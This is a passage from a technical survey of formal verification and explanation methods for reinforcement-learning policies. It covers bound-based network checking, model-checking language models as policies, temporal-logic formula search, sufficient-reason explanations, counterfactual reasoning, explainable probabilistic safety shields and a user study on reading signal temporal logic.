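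Some tools search for an unsafe input directly, as the solver did with extracted trees. Others calculate bounds that are certain to contain every possible output, but may also contain outputs that the network never produces. This is over-approximation. Say the network's score for "slow" is $r$ and its score for "fast" is $r - 0.5$. "Fast" always scores 0.5 less, so the network is safe. A simple tool might calculate the bounds on each score separately:

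- "slow" scores between 1.6 and 2.4
- "fast" scores between 1.1 and 1.9
- "fast" minus "slow" is therefore between −1.3 and 0.3

Any difference of zero or more counts as unsafe, so these bounds overlap the unsafe set. The overlap doesn't show whether an unsafe difference can occur, because it arises from the tool combining the highest score for "fast" with the lowest score for "slow", which come from different readings.

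The tool can try again with smaller ranges. For readings from 1.6 to 2.0, and also for readings from 2.0 to 2.4, the difference is between −0.9 and −0.1. These bounds don't overlap the unsafe set, which proves that the network is safe for every reading from 1.6 to 2.4.

If the bounds had fallen entirely inside the unsafe set, every reading would have led to an unsafe choice. For this kind of check, Marzari and colleagues formally define a violation as only that case. But a single unsafe reading breaks the requirement, so a network without a violation by their definition may still be unsafe.

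Splitting the inputs can take a very long time. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a value or output zero, so 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of these states. Checking these networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Bounds and clever splitting still make many practical cases manageable.

Finding every unsafe input is harder still, though it would usefully explain where a policy fails. On one benchmark in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. A probabilistic method mapped 90.5 per cent of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. The partial map may be good enough for deciding where a policy needs more training, but it doesn't prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

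Another problem for checks over time is state explosion, because every feature multiplies the number of possible states. In the platelet model, the features have about 12 billion combinations of values, but the model's rules, including a limit on total stock, reduce this to 1.68 million states. Building only the chain for one policy helps a great deal, but that chain can also become too large, especially if the policy chooses at random. If states are continuous, the tool has to bound where the system might be, and these bounds tend to loosen with each step.

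The platelet and bridge models were small enough for a checker to find the best possible values without a neural network, so researchers could have used model checking to find a safer policy instead of checking a worse one. Gross responds that, as models grow, solving the full MDP becomes impractical sooner than checking a single policy. That is plausible, but neither case study tests it on a model too large to solve.

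### Language models as policies

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are difficult to handle with tools that analyse a network's internal calculations. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem, partly because a transformer's decisions can depend on a long history. A method that only queries the policy avoids this analysis. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used such a method to check language models with Storm.

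Their program turns each state into a prompt that describes the task and the current situation. A parser converts the language model's reply into an action. If the parser can't find a valid action, it can use a default. The result therefore applies to the combination of prompt, language model, parser and default, and rewording the prompt could change it.

The researchers tested five small open models on three tasks and compared them with RL policies. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. Four of the language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the RL policy. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but its chain had only four states, too few to include a route to the goal. An agent that always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top row would also have four states. Checking only whether the agent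 avoided the water would have made Mistral look like the best policy.

In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a simple stock market, one went bankrupt with probability 0.15 and three never did. The remaining model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before answering, didn't finish within the five-hour limit.

The completed chains had between 4 and 691 states. Waiting for the language models to answer took most of the time. Llama 3.2 needed about one second per state for the largest chain, while DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. At those rates, a chain as large as the one for platelet stockouts would take about an hour and a half with Llama and 54 days with DeepSeek.

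Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A deployed model that samples its answers could behave differently. The Crazy Climber example showed that checking one action per state can miss a collision that is certain to happen. The software that ran the models didn't provide the probabilities of alternative answers, so the researchers couldn't build the full chain.

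The method also assumes that the policy is memoryless, so each prompt describes only the current state. Many language-model agents keep a record of earlier steps and may act differently in the same state depending on how they reached it. To check such an agent exactly, a researcher would have to include the relevant history in the state. In Frozen Lake, where each move has up to three outcomes, each additional remembered move could triple the number of histories to check.

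## Logical formulas that describe a policy or justify an action

A model checker can only check a requirement that somebody has already written. If nobody knows how to describe a policy's behaviour, researchers can search for a formula that fits it, though the result comes without a proof. Another technique starts from a single action and proves which features of the state were enough to guarantee it.

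### Temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds statements about whole runs from facts about single states, such as "docked". These facts are called predicates. Four operators place them in time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example for the ledge robot |
|---|---|---|
| G (always) | True at every step | G(not fallen): the robot never falls |
| F (eventually) | True at some step | F(docked): the robot docks sooner or later |
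| X (next) | True at the next step | X(d = 2): one move from now, the robot is at d = 2 |
| U (until) | The first part stays true until the second becomes true | (d ≥ 2) U docked: the robot stays at d = 2 or further away until it docks |

"Until" requires the second part to happen, so a robot that stayed at d = 4 forever would not satisfy the last formula. F is the same operator as the diamond in PCTL.

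### Searching for a formula that fits

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, search among formulas with two parts, a task that the agent eventually completes and a constraint that it always respects:

$$\phi = F(\text{task}) \wedge G(\text{constraint}).$$

The user supplies the predicates, and every candidate formula uses all of them. A list of yes-or-no settings determines whether each predicate is negated, which of the two parts it belongs to, and how "and" and "or" join it to the others. Three predicates give 96 candidates and four give 640.

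Scoring a candidate by counting how many recorded runs satisfy it can give a perfect score to a formula that doesn't describe the policy. For example, F(docked or fallen) is true of every run of every ledge policy. Yuasa and colleagues instead train a new policy for each candidate, with rewards for satisfying the formula, and compare its choices with those of the original policy. A policy trained on F(docked or fallen) gets full reward even if it acts at random, so it is unlikely to match the original.

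The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_\phi$ the one trained for the formula, the divergence in state $s$ is

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

which is 0 when the two policies choose each action with the same probability. If the original goes slow with probability 0.9 and the new policy tosses a coin, the divergence is 0.51. The overall score averages this over sampled states and gives more weight to states where the original policy strongly favours one action. A state where the original is itself indifferent gets no weight, since any action there is compatible with its preferences.

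The search starts from a random formula, changes one setting at a time, and moves to the best-scoring neighbour. If no neighbour is better, it tries other combinations of "and" and "or", then looks at the neighbours of the next-best formulas. It repeats this process from several random starting points.

To test the method, Yuasa and colleagues trained policies on known formulas and tried to recover them:

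| Task | Candidates | Searches that recovered the formula | Candidates examined in those searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 640 | 2 of 10 | 8–10% |
| Parking a car | 96 | 3 of 8 | 29–38% |
| Robot navigation | 96 | 6 of 8 | 22–30% |

Most individual searches failed in the first two tasks, but repeating the search worked because the correct formula always had the best score overall. Its divergence was 0.00 in parking and navigation. Separately trained networks seldom match that closely, and the test may have been easier than usual if the new policies were trained with the same settings and random seed as the original.

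A navigation policy trained on an ordinary reward was harder to explain. The best formula was "eventually, the robot reaches the goal or is not at the vase; always, it avoids hazards". Yuasa and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the policy reached the goal only about 60 per cent of the time and sometimes hit the vase, and because the method can't leave a predicate out. However, the first half is true of any run in which the robot is away from the vase for a single step, so it is almost as uninformative as "docked or fallen". The second-best formula, whose task was eventually *not* to be at the goal, had a divergence of 0.00030504, compared with 0.00030501 for the best. The researchers trained only one policy per candidate formula in this experiment, so chance in training could easily account for the difference.

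The method also requires a lot of computation, because each candidate needs its own training run and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Yuasa and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for users to choose the predicates and the assumption that the original policy is close to optimal.

Even with a perfect score, the formula is still a hypothesis about behaviour. For the ledge robot, a policy trained to satisfy F(docked) ∧ G(not fallen) would choose the same actions as the robot's own policy, so the formula would fit perfectly. But a model checker would show that the robot satisfies it with probability only 0.91. The formula describes well what the policy achieves when it can, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will achieve it.

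### The status of a rule at one moment

A formula about a whole run doesn't show where in the run things went wrong. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) takes LTL rules that come from experts or from a formula search and works out the status of each rule at a chosen step. A rule is active while its outcome still depends on what happens next, satisfied at the step that completes it, inactive when it currently requires nothing, and violated if the run breaks it. The user can also get the status of each part of a rule, which helps locate the part that failed.

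Suppose the rule is F(docked). In a run from d = 4 to d = 2 to the dock, the rule is active at the first two positions and satisfied at the dock. In a run that ends in a fall, it is violated throughout, even at d = 4, when the robot could still have docked. The definitions use the complete run, so a supervisor can use them to diagnose a run afterwards but not to predict a fall.

Brindise and colleagues applied this to an agent learning to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. Their rule was G(key → F open door), which means that whenever the agent has the key, it eventually opens the door. After 20 rounds of training, the agent reached the key in 21 of 25 test runs but opened the door in only one of them. After 40 rounds, it did both in 11 of 25 runs, and in seven of those it took at most ten steps to get from the key to the door. The reward curve shows that the agent improved,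 but not which part of the task it had learned.

These summaries also need careful reading. After 20 rounds, the four runs that never reached the key still satisfy the rule, because it requires nothing until the agent has the key. After 32 rounds, the agent appeared to reach the chest earlier on average than it opened the door, even though the door blocks the way to the chest. The chest average came from only two of 100 runs, both unusually quick.

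### Features that guarantee an action

A sufficient reason for an action is a set of features which, held at their current values, guarantees the same action whatever the other features are. Let $v$ be the current state and $E$ a set of features. Then $E$ is a sufficient reason if

$$\text{for every state } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) = \pi(v).$$

All the features together are always a sufficient reason, but not a useful one. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it would mean the rest no longer guarantee the action. A simple algorithm finds a minimal reason by starting with every feature and trying to drop them one at a time. At each attempt, a verifier searches for a state that has the same values for the remaining features but leads to a different action. If no such state exists, the algorithm drops the feature permanently.

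Suppose the ledge robot is loaded and at d = 3, where it goes slow:

| Feature to drop | Search for the verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A state with d = 3 where the robot goes fast | None exists, so drop the load |
| Distance | Any state where the robot goes fast | d = 4, so keep the distance |

The distance alone is a sufficient reason. This proves that the load played no part in the choice.

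A minimal reason may not be the smallest one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network with three inputs, all equal to 1. The third input is enough to guarantee the output on its own, while the first two are enough only together. If the algorithm tries to drop the third input first, it is left with the other two, a reason twice as large as necessary.

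A researcher can find the smallest sufficient reason for an action by looking for sets of features whose change could alter that action. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set, since otherwise the whole set could change and alter the action. The smallest collection with a feature from every set is therefore the smallest sufficient reason. These sets can be easier to find than the reasons themselves because small changes often alter a network's output.

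A sufficient reason also fixes features at exact values. "The distance is 3" guarantees a slow move but doesn't show that the robot also goes slow at d = 2. For policies with discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) addresses this by computing the connected region of states around the current one in which the action stays the same, along with the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. If one step in this search changes the distance by one cell or switches the load, the region around the loaded robot at d = 3 contains four states (d = 2 and d = 3, each with and without a load). The smallest change that makes the robot go fast is moving it back to d = 4. The search is exact and only queries the policy. *STACHE* also tracks how a policy's decisions change from erratic to stable during training.

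### Reasons that cover several steps

Explaining each step of a run separately can repeat information. In a run from d = 4 to d = 2 to the dock, the robot goes fast and then slow, and the reason given for each action is the robot's distance at that step. But after going fast from d = 4, the robot can only need to act again at d = 2. The first distance therefore guarantees both actions, and the second is redundant.

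Bassan and colleagues define sufficient reasons for whole runs in this way, using rules for which states can follow which. They compare four ways of computing them:

- **Whole run:** link a copy of the network for each step and treat the result as one large network.
- **Separate steps:** explain each step independently and combine the reasons.
- **Forward:** drop features from the first step, then the second, and so on, while applying the transition rules. Each check needs only one copy of the network.
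- **Backward:** find changes that could alter an action at one step, then check whether earlier steps allow them.

They tested these on agents that crossed a grid, with eight input features and four possible actions. The agents produced 100 runs of 6 to 14 steps. The researchers explained each full run and every shorter opening part of it, 931 cases in total, with a time limit of three hours per step.

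| Goal | Method | Average time | Average size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reason | Whole run | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| | Separate steps | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| | Forward | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest reason | Whole run | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| | Separate steps | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| | Forward | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| | Backward | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The size of a reason is the number of feature values that have to stay fixed, counted over all steps. Combining minimal reasons for each step doesn't guarantee a minimal reason for the whole run. Using the transition rules cut the size of minimal reasons from 34 to 18 without taking longer. Times and sizes are averaged over solved cases only, so the averages for methods that solved few cases may reflect the easier ones.

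The sizes for the whole-run method look too large. Its biggest "minimal" reason had 112 values, which is every feature at every step of a 14-step run. If none of them could be dropped, no smaller reason would exist for that run, yet the other methods found smaller reasons in almost every case. Some of these searches may have returned an answer before they finished dropping features. The comparison between the forward and separate-step methods doesn't depend on the whole-run sizes.

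In one eight-step run with 64 feature values, the smallest sufficient reason had only five. Fixing some of the location readings at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth forced the agent to follow the same path. These five values don't show why the path was a good one, because a sufficient reason links inputs to actions and leaves out rewards and consequences.

### Should high-stakes explanations be rigorous?

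Most methods that rank features by importance are heuristic. They try a sample of changes or approximate the network, and they guarantee nothing about untested states. Bassan and colleagues, citing João Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, argue that this lack of guarantees hinders the use of such methods in critical systems, where regulators set high standards. A user generally can't tell which heuristic explanations are wrong, so a method's good average record is little help in investigating a particular decision. Bassan and colleagues also report that popular heuristic methods often gave unsound explanations in their tests.

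A common way to score features, based on Shapley values, can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose half of the ledge robot's records show it loaded at d = 2, going slow, and the other half show it unloaded at d = 4, going fast. Before any feature is known, the chance of "slow" is 50 per cent. For a loaded robot at d = 2, revealing the load first raises this to 100 per cent, and revealing the distance then changes nothing. If the distance comes first, it adds the 50 points and the load adds none. Each feature therefore scores an average of 25 points, although the policy ignores the load. A version that varies the features independently would avoid this mistake, but a user has to know which version produced the score.

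Such scores are only meant to give a ranking, so the lack of a guarantee is not a flaw in the scores themselves. But people often read more into them. An investigator who reads "load: 25 points" will probably conclude that the load affected the decision.

The more practical objection is scale. The algorithm that drops features needs a computationally demanding verifier query for every feature. The grid agents had eight inputs, but a policy that reads a screen of 7,000 pixels would need 7,000 queries to explain one action, each on a much larger network. Bassan and colleagues name scaling beyond simple agents as the main next step. For large networks, a reason may also include many features, and a proof that 3,000 pixels guarantee an action would be rigorous but explain little.

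Another objection is that the definition covers inputs that can't occur, which can make reasons larger than they need to be. A verifier would reject "loaded" as a sufficient reason for going slow, because a loaded robot at d = 4 goes fast. But if the robot is never loaded at d = 4, being loaded does guarantee a slow move in every state that occurs. The transition rules that Bassan and colleagues use partly address this by excluding states that can't follow from the previous step. However, if someone excludes a state that turns out to be possible, the guarantee may fail in that state.

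Heuristic and rigorous methods can also be combined. Finding a reason takes many queries to a verifier, but checking a proposed reason takes only one. A researcher could use a fast heuristic to propose a set of features, use the verifier to search for a counterexample, and add features if it finds one. Rigour is most justified when a policy has few inputs with clear meanings and someone has to rely on a definite claim. For example, an accident investigator may need to rule out the load as a cause.

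### What another policy would have done in the same run

An investigator may also want to know whether a different policy would have prevented the accident. Ordinary model checking gives each policy's risk over all possible runs, but this question is about one run in which particular chance events happened. Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, extend probabilistic temporal logic to express it. Their operator

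$$I@t.\,P_{=?}(\phi)$$

gives the probability that $\phi$ would have been true if a change $I$, usually a switch to another policy, had taken effect $t$ steps before the end of the observed run, with the same luck. With $t = 0$ and no change, it is the ordinary probability from the current state.

The difficulty is to define "the same luck". Kazemi and colleagues represent each random step as a contest between possible next states:

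$$s' = \arg\max_j \left[\log P(j \mid s,a) + g_j\right].$$

The random numbers $g_j$ come from a Gumbel distribution, so each state is selected with its correct probability. After observing a run, the method keeps only values of $g_j$ that would have produced it, then repeats the selection under the other policy. In the paper's example, pressing a switch changes a light with probability 0.9, and leaving it alone changes the light with probability 0.1. The light is on, nobody presses the switch, and the light goes off. If somebody had pressed the switch, the light would have gone off with probability 1 instead of 0.9, because any random numbers that turn it off without a press also turn it off with one.

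The answer can depend on this choice of model. Suppose the ledge robot goes fast from d = 4 to d = 2 without sliding, then goes slow, slides and falls. Would it have docked if it had always gone slow? If luck means whether the floor was slippery at each moment, the robot would certainly have docked, because it would have reached d = 3 on its first move and slid safely into the dock on its second. The Gumbel model gives docking a probability of about 0.80, even though both models agree on every ordinary probability in the MDP. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that an MDP doesn't uniquely determine its counterfactuals. Someone who knows how the floor works should build that knowledge into the model before using the result to assign blame.

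They tested the logic on four tasks in small grid worlds, including one where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They compared policies trained for 10 million steps with policies trained for only 200, and checked whether each would complete its task with probability at least 0.9. The well-trained policies passed in every case and the others failed, whether the switch came at the start of the run or ten steps later. The two groups of policies differed so much that these tests provide little evidence of how well the method separates similar ones.

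The verdicts are also statistical, because the program samples runs instead of calculating probabilities exactly. No verdict needed more than 125 samples. For the pass-or-fail checks, Kazemi and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a policy that clearly meets the requirement and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing one that clearly misses it. Wrongly passing a policy is the more dangerous error for a safety requirement, so a safety engineer would want a limit much lower than 20 per cent, which would require more samples.

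## Safety shields that explain which actions they block

Formulas and sufficient reasons describe a policy without changing it. If they show that a robot would go fast at d = 3, somebody still has to retrain the network. A shield checks each action while the system runs and blocks those whose risk is too high.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. Designers compute both kinds from a specification and a model of the environment, without needing the agent's network, so the same shield works for any policy and still works after retraining.

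### Computing the ledge robot's shield

The strictest shields allow an action only if the agent can avoid unsafe states forever afterwards, whatever happens. The ledge robot has no such action, because at every distance bad luck can eventually take it over the ledge. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk instead. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, over the next $h$ steps, as

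$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\text{risk}(s',h-1).$$

Here $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of violating the specification from $s'$ in the remaining steps. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after $a$. The shield allows $a$ if the risk of $a$ is no higher than a chosen threshold.

Suppose the ledge robot's owners set the threshold at 0.095. No run lasts more than three moves, so any $h$ of three or more gives the same risks:

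| State | Risk of slow | Risk of fast | Category | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | 0.091 | 0.090 | Safe | Both |
| d = 3 | 0.090 | 0.100 | Critical | Slow |
| d = 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | Dangerous | Slow, as a fallback |

A state is safe if every action is within the threshold, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are but the specification has not yet been violated. It is unsafe once the specification has been violated, which for this robot means it has fallen. "Safe" is relative, since even at d = 4 the robot has at least a 9 per cent chance of falling.

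A shield needs a fallback rule for dangerous states, where it would otherwise block every action. Rieder and colleagues allow only the least risky action in these states. A designer could also specify a fixed response, such as braking or landing.

The trained policy never chooses a blocked action, so this shield leaves the policy's risk of falling at 0.09. But if the network had learned to go fast at d = 3, the shield would make it go slow there and reduce the risk from 0.10 to 0.09, even if nobody had discovered the fault.

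Rieder and colleagues base their shield on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), which compares each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. Its rule allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk in that state. With $\delta = 0.95$, the rule blocks the same actions for the ledge robot, and it needs no fallback because the safest action always passes. However, if the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, however small. This happened in every task tested in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026).

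### Small risks can add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't guarantee the same limit for a whole run. Suppose a robot has to pass three icy patches, each with a 0.1 chance of a fall, and can go around the first two but not the third. The shield's threshold is 0.2. It allows the robot to cross the first patch because the calculated risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which assumes that the robot will then go around the second. If the robot gets across, the risk for crossing the second patch is also 0.19, so the shield allows that too. A robot that tries to cross all three patches therefore has a 0.271 chance of falling, which is above the threshold.

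These numbers match an example by Heck and colleagues. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem but accepts it, since the alternative is to block actions because of risks the agent has already survived. The ledge robot happens to avoid the problem. The riskiest behaviour its shield allows is going slow throughout, which has a total risk of 0.091.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes interfering with a policy that meets it. In one example, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, so an ideal shield would leave it alone. A policy that takes it in both rooms is certain to fail. But the shield observes only the room the agent has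 entered, so it can't distinguish the two policies. It must either let the second policy fail or interfere with an acceptable one.

The gap also appeared in their experiments. On a power-management task with a limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A variant of the shield by Jansen and colleagues did not change this probability. Heck and colleagues built a new shield from logged behaviour, which reduced the probability to 0.097 and still allowed 91 per cent of the agent's choices.

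The new shield takes the agent's history into account, so it may sometimes allow an action and sometimes block it in the same state. An explanation that refers only to the current state would be incomplete. Heck and colleagues also built shields without memory that keep the guarantee, but these can be much more restrictive. In one drone task, the shield without memory allowed 24 per cent of choices, while the one with memory allowed 66 per cent.

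### Three trees for one shield

Designers usually store a shield as a table of the actions allowed in each state. The table can have hundreds of thousands of entries, and it doesn't show why an action is forbidden, such as "fast" at d = 3. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with three levels of trees.

The top level is a decision tree that sorts states into the four risk categories. For the ledge robot, it could be:

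```
Is d at most 0?
    yes: unsafe
    no:  Is d exactly 2?
        yes: dangerous
        no:  Is d exactly 3?
            yes: critical
            no:  safe
```

This tree must be exact, unlike one that imitates a neural policy, so Rieder and colleagues grow it until it classifies every state in the model correctly.

The middle level explains which actions the shield allows. Each critical or dangerous leaf of the risk tree gets its own action tree, which covers only the states in that leaf. For the ledge robot, these trees have a single node, "slow". In a driving example from Rieder and colleagues, a state is critical if an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres ahead. The action tree shows that the car must brake if the distance is less than 5 metres, but may either brake or keep its speed if the distance is greater.

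At the bottom level, a user can ask why the shield blocks a particular action. The program assumes that the agent takes the blocked action and then acts as safely as possible. It collects the most probable paths to a violation until their total probability passes the threshold, and joins paths with the same beginning into an execution tree. For "fast" at d = 3, one path is enough, since the robot slides over the ledge with probability 0.10. The tree is a counterexample for a single action, of the kind used in model checking to explain why a requirement fails.

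An execution tree rules out the objection that the agent could have taken the blocked action and then recovered. It isn't a forecast of what the agent would do, because the neural policy might act less safely afterwards.

### How much the hierarchy saves

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task, all with an unlimited horizon ($h = \infty$). In Frozen Lake, where each move has a 0.05 chance of slipping in another direction, the threshold was 0.075. One execution tree showed that moving north from one cell led to a hole with probability 0.08. The other two tasks were a highway, where a car had to stay 20 metres from other vehicles, and an airport, where an aircraft had to stay near the centreline and keep its heading within 20 degrees. Both had a threshold of 0, so outside dangerous states the shield allowed only actions after which the agent could avoid any violation.

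The Frozen Lake grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells, with ten random layouts of each size. The trees stayed small even on the largest grids when about 4 per cent of cells were holes, but they grew when 20 per cent were holes, because cells surrounded by several holes made it harder to separate critical states from dangerous ones.

For the other tasks, Rieder and colleagues report the size of the table and the number of nodes in each tree:

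| Task | Table entries | Whole shield as one tree | Risk tree | Action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, one version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, another version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

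To find out which actions the shield allows in a critical state, a user needs the risk tree and one action tree. Together, these have about 102 nodes for three lanes with variable speed, compared with 555 for the single tree. They are also smaller than the single tree for two lanes with variable speed (42 nodes instead of 113) and for one version of the taxiing task (27 instead of 39). In the remaining three tasks, they are slightly larger.

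Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest task, the single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and the hierarchy makes the part a user needs about five times smaller again. The paper's appendix gives different sizes for that task, just under 70 nodes for the risk tree and an average of 36 for the action trees, but the total is similar.

The action trees also vary more in size than the averages show. For two lanes with variable speed, one action tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. The risk tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves. At least one leaf is safe and one unsafe, so at most three can lead to action trees. Because one action tree has 81 nodes, the average can only be 33 if there are exactly three, with about 99 nodes in total. The complete hierarchy therefore has about 108 nodes, almost as many as the single tree, so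 it divides the explanation into parts but hardly shortens it.

### Predicates that do the reasoning

The trees are also small in large part because they use predicates that people wrote for each task. In Frozen Lake, these include the distance to the nearest hole in each compass direction. One highway predicate calculates how much room the car would have left if it accelerated, given both vehicles' speeds and the 20-metre safety margin. A tree needs only one test to use the result, but the predicate contains the calculation of the action's consequence.

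This can make an explanation better. "A slide on a fast move would take the robot over the ledge" gives a reason that "d is at most 3" leaves out. But someone has to know the task well enough to write the predicate, and a node count doesn't measure that effort.

With three lanes and variable speed, the risk tree is large because of special cases, such as moving into the right-hand lane and braking before reaching the vehicle ahead. Rieder and colleagues report that another predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically but would require more detailed domain knowledge. They want to automate the search for predicates. They don't report tree sizes without the hand-written predicates, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the predicates and how much from the hierarchy.

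### The shield is explained, the policy is not

The trees explain why the shield forbids an action, but not why the network prefers one of the remaining actions. At d = 4, the shield allows the ledge robot to go fast or slow, and the trees don't explain why it goes fast. At d = 3, the shield allows only "slow", so its explanation also explains what the robot does. The method is therefore most informative when the shield leaves little choice. Rieder and colleagues say they aim to explain only the safety aspect of the agent's behaviour.

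Errors in the world model also lead to errors in the explanation. If the ledge robot actually slid three times in ten, both actions at d = 4 would have a risk of at least 0.21, but the risk tree would still classify d = 4 as safe. In the three-lane highway task with variable speed, shielded agents crashed a few times during training even though the threshold was 0. Rieder and colleagues attribute these crashes to inaccuracies in the model.

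Designers can rely less on a fixed model by learning from experience. Jansen and colleagues estimate how other agents move by observing them in smaller settings, then use the estimates to calculate risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield as new data arrive. But the agent may have to try actions outside the shield's limits to collect those data, so improving the model can reduce safety during learning. The explanations would also have to change with the shield.

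Rieder and colleagues describe their explainable shields as compact and comprehensible. They find experimental support for compactness in some tasks, but they measure explainability only by tree size and leave a user study for future work.

Rieder and colleagues also claim that, to the best of their knowledge, their framework is the first to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees for RL. As worded, the claim is too broad, because the toy Pong tree by Bastani and colleagues and the driving program by Verma and colleagues already combined a readable policy with proofs in 2018. Rieder and colleagues distinguish their work from methods such as VIPER, whose trees imitate the agent's policy. Their own trees describe the shield and leave the network in control, so the trees don't have to perform the task well.

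The narrower claim of being first to explain a shield's decisions with a hierarchy of trees is more plausible, although others were already working on explanations for shields. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where no shield can meet the specification and the designer needs to know why. *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield to decide when a robot should explain its actions and tests this approach with 26 participants, but its shield enforces people's preferences instead of a safety specification.

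## Whether people understand formal explanations

Researchers often call formulas, trees and shields interpretable because they have exact meanings, usually without testing whether people can interpret them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic to interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social-science research to support their methods, and none included an experiment in which anyone except its own authors tried to interpret a specification.

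### Deciding whether a specification is safe

Siu and colleagues ran such an experiment with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to temporal logic. For example, $G_{[0,3]}(d \ge 1)$ means that the ledge robot's distance stays at 1 or more from the start until the third move. Suppose a designer proposes a formula as a rule for runs that start at d = 4, and the owner wants to know whether every run that obeys the rule ends at the dock. There are three possible answers:

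| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| $G_{[0,3]}(d \ge 1)$ | Valid: every run that obeys it docks |
| $G_{[0,3]}(d \ge 2)$ | Invalid: no run can obey it |
| $F_{[0,3]}(d \le 1)$ | Invalid: a run that falls can also obey it |

The last rule is easy to misjudge because a run through distances 4, 2 and 1 obeys it and docks. But a run through 4, 2 and 0 also obeys it, since 0 is less than 1.

The 62 participants judged specifications for a grid version of capture the flag, choosing between the same three answers. Each specification limited the blue team's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants first answered practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text with every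 symbol translated, and some as decision trees.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly (45 per cent). Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50 per cent.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who did this would approve the rule $F_{[0,3]}(d \le 1)$. In a safety check, wrongly approving a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits an accident.

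The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the text, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

People also had little sense of when they were wrong. They were only negligibly more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones (an effect size of 0.09). The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were highly confident in both their correct and incorrect answers.

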